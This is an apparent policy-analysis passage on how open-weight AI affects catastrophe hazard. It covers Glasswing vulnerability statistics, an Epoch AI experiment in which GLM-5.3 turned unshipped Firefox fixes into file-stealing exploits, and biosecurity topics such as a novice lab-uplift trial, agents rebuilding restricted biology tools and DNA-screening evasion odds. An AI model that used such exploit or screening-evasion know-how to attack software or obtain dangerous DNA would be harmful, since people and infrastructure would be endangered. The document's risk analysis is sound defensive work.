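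| Distribution of losses | Hazard at 100,000 attacks a year | Hazard at 900,000 attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 1.1 million |
| Any distribution with losses capped at $1 trillion | 0 | 0 |

Changing α from 1 to 1.5 cuts the hazard by a factor of 10,000, a much larger effect than that of the ninefold rise in attacks. Knowing the number of attacks is therefore of little use without knowing the shape of the tail.

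The Japanese figures show part of the tail of the distribution, though they count people affected and not money lost. Among reports with a known size, 103 breaches affected over 100,000 people, 41 of those affected over a million, and 6 affected over ten million. The share that reaches the next level falls from 40% to 15%, while under a power law it would stay the same. Very large breaches are rarer than a power law would predict probably because the number of customers a company has limits how many people's records it can lose. Since the harm from stolen records is bounded, nobody can extrapolate from it to the collapse of a country's power supply.

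The value of q also depends on the new attackers' motives. The NCSC's annual review (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026) says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Thieves generally need banks and payment systems to keep working, so if most of the additional attackers are thieves, q is lower for their attacks than for those of a state preparing for war. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about three-quarters were linked to states. Those states had skilled hackers before any of these models existed, so cheap models may help them less than they help a small criminal group.

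Ordinary attacks can also make a catastrophe more likely. If many happen at once, they can exhaust the people who respond to them, leaving nobody to contain a more dangerous one. Attacks on a shared supplier can spread to thousands of organisations. In either case q rises with λ, and the hazard grows faster than the number of attacks. But q may instead fall if a wave of bounded losses frightens companies into repairing weaknesses that a more destructive attacker would have used.

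A rise in attacks on industrial equipment would be a better warning sign than a rise in stolen records, because the possible losses are less clearly bounded. In August, before the autumn rise, American agencies said that hackers were using AI-generated scripts to probe Siemens controllers, which run pumps and other machinery in the energy, water and farming industries. The hackers were still scouting targets and developing their tools, but the agencies warned that a successful attack could damage equipment or endanger people (Greig 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). Even so, damage to one water plant would fall far short of a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

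### What three quiet months can rule out

The lack of a catastrophe after GLM-5.3's release is even weaker evidence than the rise in attacks. With a constant hazard rate of h per year, the chance of three months without a catastrophe is e^(−h/4). That chance is 99.98% at a hazard of 0.1% a year, 99.75% at 1% and 88% at 50%. At 95% confidence, three months without a catastrophe rule out only values of h above about 12, or about one catastrophe a month.

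Someone who began the autumn thinking that yearly hazards of 0.1% and 10% were equally likely should now give the 10% hazard a probability of 49.4%. Lambert can fairly cite the quiet months against predictions of immediate collapse, but not as evidence that the yearly hazard is low.

The hazard may not have been constant either. Attackers need time to learn a new model and build tools around it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in AISI's tests, had been available to download for only about a month when the FBI issued its December warning.

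## Project Glasswing and the Firefox experiment: can patching lower the floor?

People can patch the software that GLM-5.3 could be used to attack, even though nobody can recall the model itself. A flaw that no longer exists on anyone's machine adds nothing to the hazard floor, however many people have a model that could have exploited it. The best-known attempt to use AI for such repairs is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave defenders Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

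### How early access works

A model that can find software flaws is useful to both attackers and the software's owners. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once the owner has written a fix and users have installed it, so it matters who searches first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Fixes to such widely used software protect many people outside the programme. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

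In October Anthropic opened its newer models to more security teams, with three levels of access that have progressively weaker safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of these levels on 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for teams with the lowest level of access, and none for teams at the next level, who may attack systems with the owner's permission.

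### Flaws found and flaws fixed

According to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. In a later survey, some partners reported a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. The 10,000 and 129,000 totals include all flaws found, whether or not they were fixed.

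Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these serious ones and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

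The shortfall was partly due to timing, since most maintainers were still within the 90 days that Anthropic allows before it publishes a flaw. But some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that used another Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They didn't have to persuade a volunteer to check and accept each repair, which seems to be a bigger obstacle than writing the repair.

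Anthropic lists its open-source findings in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the breakdown for 2 November.

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The 217 fixes are only 0.6% of Anthropic's 37,966 findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says this "looks like a staggering failure", but the percentage exaggerates the problem because the 37,966 are what Anthropic (2026) calls candidates, meaning all suspected flaws, counted before anyone checks them. The ledger also leaves out the software that partners scanned themselves, and it may miss some repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing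 Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes when the ledger showed 202.

The trend is harder to excuse, because the ledger gained 4,613 findings and only 15 fixes between the September and November tallies. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It has since let maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves.

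### What outsiders concluded

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, doubts Anthropic's statement that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, because so many have turned out to be duplicates. The discrepancy arises because Anthropic, according to its glossary, counts a finding as real even if it duplicates another or the maintainer declines to fix it. The rate therefore measures the model's accuracy, not how useful its reports are.

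Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low severity. Curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, which makes it a hard test, but its maintainers still had to check the reports.

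Epoch AI found that after the launch, 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. It could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from heavier spending on the search. Repairing a flaw removes it either way, but if older models could have found the same flaws, attackers could have found them too, and the repairs were more urgent than Anthropic's account implies.

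The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic can't publish details of an unrepaired flaw without helping attackers, so it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding. The fingerprint lets outsiders confirm later that Anthropic hasn't altered the record, but it doesn't show that the flaw was serious.

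VulnCheck has traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Attackers may have had little use for the rest, or maintainers may have fixed them in time, but the low count doesn't mean that such flaws are unexploitable. OpenAI reported in November that its GPT-6 Cyber model had reproduced 1,724 known flaws in the Linux kernel and written 948 working exploits, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

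### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time a published software fix takes to reach users' machines. During the gap, an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Finding it used to take experts weeks. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited, and in a 2020 study by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 published flaws took a month or more to exploit.

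Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much AI speeds up turning security fixes into exploits. They gave Mythos Preview 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. It wrote eight working exploits in about 12 hours, while Mozilla took a median of 19 days to ship the fixes. They also gave it 21 fixes for Windows, whose source code Microsoft keeps private. The model again produced eight full exploits, for about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but the model triggered 13 of those 14. Companies that use such ratings to decide which fixes to install first may therefore be relying on ratings designed with human attackers in mind.

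### The Firefox and Chrome experiment

In October, Epoch AI researchers ran a similar test with the open-weight GLM-5.3, this time attacking the whole browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). They designed the test to simulate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They gave the model a Firefox release, simple tools and only the information that was public on the day of that release. Mozilla adds security fixes to its public code before shipping them and describes them as ordinary improvements (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). After an initial instruction to look for unshipped fixes, GLM-5.3 worked without help.

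GLM-5.3 was asked to build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing for each. It had 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards intervened, though the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

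The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The $1,000 is therefore the cost of one more attack after this preparation. At that price, an attacker who wanted a working exploit for every weekly release would pay about $52,000 a year.

The six successes are less independent than they look, because attacks on the most recent versions needed a second flaw, unknown to Mozilla, and GLM-5.3 rediscovered the same one each time. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks harder but have not shown that it prevents them.

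The same method failed against Chrome at a similar total cost of around $100,000. The researchers don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The Firefox experiment ended with a stolen file in a test environment, and a criminal would still have to lure victims to the page and avoid detection.

### When a fix helps attackers

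Attackers can study the fix for every flaw that Glasswing repairs. Whether publishing a fix makes a machine safer depends on how quickly its owner installs it. Suppose attackers have a 0.1% chance each day of discovering a hidden flaw, and publishing a fix raises that to 5% until the machine is updated. Without a published fix, if the flaw remained for 1,000 days, the chance that attackers would discover it in that time is 63%.

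| Time until the update is installed | Chance that attackers can exploit the flaw first |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 10% |
| 7 days | 30% |
| 19 days | 62% |
| Never | Nearly 100% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Publication protects people who update quickly, does little for those who take weeks, and harms those who never update.

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to general release sooner, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix. Secrecy has limits, however, because a strong model can study a fix without the source code, as the Windows results show, and because few people can test a fix that is kept private.

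### A model of the stock of flaws

Let S be the number of flaws in the software people are using, λ the number of new flaws a year (no longer the number of attacks, as in the previous section) and μ the yearly rate at which people remove each flaw. A flaw then lasts 1/μ years on average, and the stock changes at the rate

dS/dt = λ − μS

The stock of flaws settles at S = λ/μ, where removals equal arrivals. If 1,000 flaws arrive each year (λ) and the annual removal rate (μ) is 0.5, the stock settles at 2,000. Either doubling μ or halving λ lowers that level to 1,000. The stock gets halfway there in about eight months if μ doubles, compared with about 17 months if λ is halved.

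Some products never receive updates, so their flaws remain until people scrap the products. The table is based on the assumptions that 5% of new flaws are in such products and that people keep these products for 15 years.

| Case | Flaws in updatable products | Flaws in products never updated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,900 | 750 | 2,650 |
| Removal twice as fast | 950 | 750 | 1,700 |
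| Half as many new flaws | 950 | 375 | 1,325 |
| Both | 475 | 375 | 850 |
| Both, and old equipment replaced after 5 years | 475 | 125 | 600 |
| Instant removal, nothing else changed | 0 | 750 | 750 |

Even instant patching leaves 750 flaws. Only safer new products or earlier replacement can reduce that number.

The model shows why finding flaws faster may help less than expected. In the first example a flaw lasts two years. Suppose it takes 18 months to find the flaw, three to fix it and three for the fix to reach users. If AI cuts the search to three months, the total falls to nine months and the stock to 750. But if the extra reports stretch the repair stage from three months to a year, the stock falls only to 1,500. If maintainers can complete only 800 repairs a year, however large the backlog, while 1,000 flaws arrive, the stock grows by 200 a year. The Glasswing ledger looks more like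 these last two cases than the one in which only the search time changes.

Flaws are also more dangerous at some stages than at others. If a flaw is ten times as dangerous after its fix becomes public, cutting the search to three months removes 63% of the flaws but only 29% of the danger. Also shortening installation from three months to a week would bring the total reduction in danger to about five-sixths.

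The benefit of a smaller stock of flaws depends on how many an attacker needs. Suppose each flaw in a company's systems independently gives an attacker a 1% chance of getting in. With 500 flaws, the attacker has a 99% chance of success. That falls to 92% with 250 flaws, 39% with 50 and 10% with ten. Most of the benefit therefore comes near the end of a clean-up, so a half-finished one can look like a failure.

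Layered defences improve these odds because an attacker needs a flaw in each layer. Halving the flaws in each of two layers leaves a quarter of the possible combinations. Anthropic says that earlier exploits Claude wrote for Firefox would have failed against the browser's sandbox, which separates a web page from the rest of the computer. GLM-5.3 got past Firefox's protections in the recent versions only by exploiting a second flaw.

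### Faster releases, safer code and newer equipment

Software companies have already begun to release fixes faster. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week and that Oracle has moved to a monthly cycle for critical fixes. Weekly releases are a large improvement but still slower than GLM-5.3. If a developer publishes fixes evenly through the week and ships them together at the end, 71% of the fixes are public for more than 48 hours before release, and 93% for more than 12 hours.

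Installation takes longer still. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses, which is probably among the faster systems, takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of the Windows devices that use it, and eleven days pass before they must restart. The rating agency Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, as Poireault's magazine reported in October.

AI can also write fixes, but its fixes can contain new flaws. If a share r of repairs introduces another flaw, the stock of flaws settles at λ/(μ(1 − r)), so a share of 20% makes it a quarter larger. The Hacker News quotes an estimate that roughly 44% of AI coding tasks introduce a security risk. That figure covers all coding, not just repairs, but it is high enough that someone should review AI-written fixes. That review falls to the people who are already short of time.

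Memory-safe languages such as Rust reduce λ by stopping a program from reading or overwriting memory it shouldn't touch, a mistake behind many serious flaws. Xiao and colleagues consider a move to such languages more durable than faster patching, though they expect some flaws to remain. For example, in October the developers of Wasmtime, a Rust program that runs untrusted code in isolation, fixed two critical flaws that could have let such code escape (The Hacker News, *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes*, 2026). The flaws were in its compiler, and writing a compiler in a safe language doesn't guarantee that the machine code it produces is safe. Using Rust only for new code lowers λ at once, but old code keeps its flaws until someone finds them or rewrites the code.

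A more ambitious approach is to write code together with a proof that it meets a precise specification, and have a computer check the proof. This can exclude whole classes of flaws, including ones no attacker has thought of. Engineers did this for a small operating-system kernel, seL4, in 2009, but the proof took far more work than the code. AI could now do much of that work. The specification is the weak point, because the proof doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out. As of 2026, the approach is promising for building new critical components but not for repairing most of the software already in use.

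Old equipment is the hardest to patch. Industrial controllers, medical devices and internet-connected gadgets often have fixed maintenance dates or software that only the manufacturer can change, and some have to run without interruption. Epoch AI's researchers are also worried about home routers and phones, where updates can take weeks or months. Replacing such equipment early is expensive, and the owner who pays for it receives only part of the benefit. Disconnecting it from the internet or restricting what can reach it is cheaper, and makes the flaws harder to exploit but doesn't remove them.

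### Whether AI favours defenders in the long run

Anthropic expects that models like Mythos Preview will eventually make software much safer, because developers will catch flaws before release. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Mozilla has argued that AI could end the era of zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about. A good argument for this is that the developer has the source code, can run many searches at once and decides when to release. If a thorough search with the best model finds nothing more, an attacker with a weaker model should find little.

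But models keep improving, and a new model may find flaws that the previous one missed. Months after Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber found another 81. Some may have come from new code, but others had probably been there all along. Defenders therefore have to repeat the search with each new model and finish the repairs before attackers have a similar one. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts that lead at six to seven months. But in the example above, a flaw still took nine months to disappear, even after AI had shortened the search.

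Open-weight models also help defenders who have no access to restricted ones. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Lambert thinks the autumn's surge of disclosures partly reflects defenders doing their job, though he expects the surge to take a long time to level off.

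Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side AI will favour overall, and the answer probably differs between products. The optimistic view is plausible for a browser that updates itself every week, because its makers can find flaws, fix them and deliver the repairs without waiting for anyone else, but it is much less plausible for a pump controller that nobody has updated in ten years. Better code also does not remove the familiar weaknesses that most of the attackers in the autumn were exploiting, such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces.

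Losses from attacks on industrial controllers are less clearly bounded than losses from stolen passwords. Patching is slowest for the equipment that could contribute most to a catastrophe, so the total number of flaws could fall a lot without lowering the hazard floor by much.

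## Biological misuse and the screening of DNA orders

Protecting people against a new disease takes even longer than getting owners to patch a pump controller, because a vaccine takes months or years to develop, test and distribute. A biological attack can also keep growing after the attacker stops, since each infected person may infect others. Both differences make biology look more dangerous than software. But biology looks safer in another way, because a hacker needs little more than information and a computer, while someone who wants to start an epidemic also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

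### The hazard as a product

Sotos's formula multiplies the number of capable people by the chance that each one acts. For a deliberate epidemic, it helps to divide it into smaller steps:

hazard per year = N × a × m × t × s

N is the number of people or groups who know enough to try, and a is the number of attempts each makes per year. The other three are probabilities: m is the probability of obtaining the materials, t is the probability of technical success once the attacker has them, and s is the probability of uncontrolled spread after that success. Sotos in effect set all three to 1 for his 179,765 authors.

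Suppose N is 100,000 and a is one in a million, which gives one attempt every ten years. If m is 30%, t is 5% and s is 20%, the hazard is 0.03% a year. These values are invented to show how the factors interact. If AI doubles both N and t, the hazard quadruples to 0.12%. Halving both m and s brings it back to 0.03%, which doesn't require controlling any AI model.

| Factor | Likely effect of spreading AI | What lowers it |
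|---|---|---|
| Number of actors (N) | Rises if advice can replace training | Safeguards on closed models; keeping dangerous knowledge out of training data |
| Attempts per actor (a) | May rise if success looks easier | Policing, vetting of laboratory staff |
| Obtaining materials (m) | Small, unless AI helps to disguise orders | Screening of DNA orders, laboratory security |
| Technical success (t) | Rises as advice improves | Safeguards on closed models; little else once weights are public |
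| Uncontrolled spread (s) | May rise with better design tools | Disease surveillance, respirators, clean air, vaccines |

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In early 2025, AI systems began to beat biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A test score does not show whether a beginner could use such a model for laboratory work, and earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer.

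*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), is the largest trial so far. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory, without a teacher. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The tasks represented the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a harmless virus.

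| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core completion rate that the designers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core completion rate that outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |

On the main measure, AI made no detectable difference, and both groups did far worse than anyone had predicted. But nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. At the internet group's completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI having slightly reduced success, or having increased it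 modestly or even greatly, though probably not fivefold. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps, leading at 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked.

The effect is much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes a 2026 experiment in which ten people without a scientific background answered written questions and 47 people with one did programming tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The contrast with the laboratory result suggests that practical work is a real obstacle.

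Bad advice from the AI also caused some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks of the AI group. One task began with a choice that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly, of whom 12 went on to succeed, so four in five seemed to have failed at the hands-on work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and 41% of those succeeded, about twice the original rate. Those 29 may have been the more able participants, so better advice would not necessarily have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%. The paper also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

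Researchers disagree about how much protection is left. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that security specialists rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience, because misuse may require only basic skills. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which the organisers had expected to be hard. But fewer than one in fourteen in either group completed the core sequence, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let participants do them separately. The trial therefore measured part of t and did not measure m or s.

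The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, what it would mean if a repeat of the trial instead found that AI made novices five times as successful. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they would expect human-caused outbreaks to become twice as likely. In the product formula, a fivefold rise in t for everyone would multiply the hazard by five. The hazard would double if novices like those in the trial accounted for a quarter of the risk and nothing else changed. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, and human-caused outbreaks include accidents, but they evidently did not think that most of the danger depends on novices.

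### People who already have training

The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* makes a related criticism of the trial, that help for experts matters more and will come first. Multiplying average probabilities can hide the importance of experts. Suppose 90% of would-be attackers are novices with a 10% chance of getting materials and a 1% chance of technical success, while the other 10% are trained and have chances of 90% and 40%. The averages are 18% and 4.9%, which multiply to 0.9%. The true average chance of getting through both steps is 3.7%, four times as high, because the attackers who are more likely to get materials are also more likely to succeed technically.

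In that example, the trained minority accounts for 98% of the hazard. An AI system that tripled the novices' rate of technical success would raise the total by 5%, while one that raised the trained minority's rate from 40% to 60% would raise it by about half. Novices would add substantially to the hazard only through N, if AI brought very large numbers of them within reach of success.

No trial of comparable size has measured how much AI helps trained people in a laboratory. In September 2026, however, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, as Gounder (2026) reports in *Anthropic report*. Biological research often has both peaceful and harmful uses, so these cases don't establish that anyone planned an attack. Anthropic could block the conversations only because the scientists were using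 a closed model.

### Open-weight models and specialised tools

The participants in the trial used models from mid-2025. Open-weight models have usually trailed closed ones by well under a year, so models that give advice of similar quality can probably be downloaded already. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection, compares 13 open-weight models on 200 questions about routine molecular biology. The models scored from 43% to 59%, and 33% is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field. The questions have the same weakness as other written tests, since none requires anyone to handle a sample.

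Reflection rated its own model, Beam, "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning that it does not materially change the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. That may well be true, but comparing Beam with other models doesn't show how much all of them together raise the threat.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models largely lack working safeguards. Most of the protection against their misuse therefore has to come from the other factors.

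Specialised biological models, which design proteins or other molecules instead of answering questions, are a separate concern. Some developers keep the code private to limit misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested how much protection this gives. AI agents had 12 hours to rebuild selected functions of three published tools, with one modest graphics processor and no internet access. The researchers gave them the training data and either the full paper describing the tool or only its abstract.

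All four agents, two of them open-weight, roughly matched a closed-source tool for designing molecules. The open-weight Kimi K3's best attempt to reproduce a well-known protein-design tool reached 98% of the original's score, and Claude Opus 5 exceeded the original's score. None of the agents clearly reproduced the most complex tool. Claude's best attempt reached 60% of that tool's score with far less varied designs, and Kimi scored zero. An average attempt cost between $13 and $31.

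Each score covers one narrow function, and the agents may have remembered published code for the two open tools. All of these are ordinary research tools, not weapons. But a developer who publishes a detailed paper and withholds the program can no longer assume that others are unable to recreate it. For now, larger tools are protected by their complexity and by the data and computing power needed to rebuild them.

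### How screening works

Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. These suppliers can screen orders by using software to compare the requested sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, verifying who the customer is, and investigating anything suspicious. They can then refuse the order and report it. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls screening the most promising point to intervene, but reports that fewer than 50 people in the world work on it full-time.

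Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA and alarmed companies and governments. The US government made it a condition of research funding only on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the rules, which come fully into force in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that the standards agency NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. A new benchtop machine must refuse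 any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. An institution can lose its funding over one researcher's violation.

The rules don't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals unless they take federal money. NTI also points out that a later administration could rewrite the policy and that NIST's work depends on funding it may not get. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, which manufacturers may offer to replace but don't have to. She adds that researchers can modify DNA in many ways without ordering it.

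AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill, introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, that would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders and would test suppliers with simulated dangerous orders. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting a legal requirement, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026). AI companies have an interest in safeguards that someone else operates, so the manufacturers' support is easier to take at face value, though they too would benefit if competitors that skip the checks had to start paying for them.

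Britain's October 2024 screening guidance was voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers as part of its Biotech Act, but the proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to follow them.

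Screening software has improved faster than the law. AI can redesign a protein so that its genetic sequence no longer resembles the one on a watch list, and a supplier may see only a short piece of that sequence. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs that their makers had updated to deal with this. Two reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that hides a recognisable mark in AI-designed proteins. Such a mark would help a supplier identify designs from tools that add it, but an attacker would presumably choose a tool that doesn't.

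### Why partial coverage disappoints

Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, has set goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen their orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% is treated as the chance that a screening supplier catches a given order, a random supplier would stop 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of dangerous orders. A buyer who can try again faces much better odds. If a share c of suppliers screen and each catches a dangerous order with probability d, the chance of getting at least one order through in k tries is

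1 − (1 − p)^k, where p = 1 − cd

The table uses d = 90% and assumes that the tries are independent.

| Suppliers that screen | 1 try | 2 tries | 3 tries | 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 71% | 84% | 95% |
| 80% | 28% | 48% | 63% | 81% |
| 100% | 10% | 19% | 27% | 41% |

Raising screening coverage from 80% to 100% hinders a persistent buyer more than raising it from 60% to 80%. The buyer's attempts with different suppliers may not be independent. If every supplier used the same screening software, the others would probably refuse any order that one refused, but a flaw in the software would also affect them all.

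A buyer who knows which suppliers are lax needs only one try, so screening by the other 80% of the market gives no protection. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies that leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This is hard to combine with the American system, because researchers who must use certified suppliers need to know which ones are certified. The conflict would disappear if every supplier screened its orders.

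Reporting changes the odds as much as refusal does. Suppose each refused order leads investigators to stop the buyer with probability r. The chance that a buyer with unlimited tries ever succeeds is then

p / (p + (1 − p)r)

At 80% coverage, the chance p that a single order succeeds is 28%. If nobody follows up refusals, a buyer who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If each refusal has a 50% chance of leading investigators to stop the buyer, the buyer's overall chance of success falls to 44%, or to 18% when every supplier screens. The new American duty to report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI may therefore do more to stop buyers than the refusals do, provided someone has time to investigate. Reporting is less useful against buyers who divide their purchases so that no supplier sees anything suspicious, which worries Kevin Esvelt of MIT. Only a system that compared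 records across suppliers would be likely to notice them.

Screening also can't reduce m to zero while other sources of material exist. If a fifth of would-be attackers could get what they need without ordering DNA, even perfect screening would not stop that fifth. They would probably be the trained people with laboratory access, who are also the most likely to succeed.

### Stopping spread

Unlike the others, the last factor, s, can be lowered without knowing who the attacker is, what they ordered or which model advised them. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals. This spending is easier to justify because it would also help in a natural pandemic.

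An epidemic grows while the reproduction number, R, is above 1. R is the average number of people each infected person infects. The effects of defences multiply, so several weak ones together can push R below 1 when none could alone. The table starts with 100 cases and R = 3, and its percentages are invented.

| Defences in use | R | New cases in the tenth round of infection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5.9 million |
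| Air cleaning that prevents 30% of infections | 2.1 | 167,000 |
| Respirators that prevent 50% | 1.5 | 5,800 |
| Both | 1.05 | 160 |
| Both, and early detection that prevents another 25% | 0.79 | 9 |

Disease surveillance, such as looking for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage, protects people only by letting officials respond to an outbreak sooner. If cases double every five days, responding 20 days earlier means one-sixteenth as many people are infected when the response begins. An early alarm is of little use, however, if officials wait for certainty before acting.

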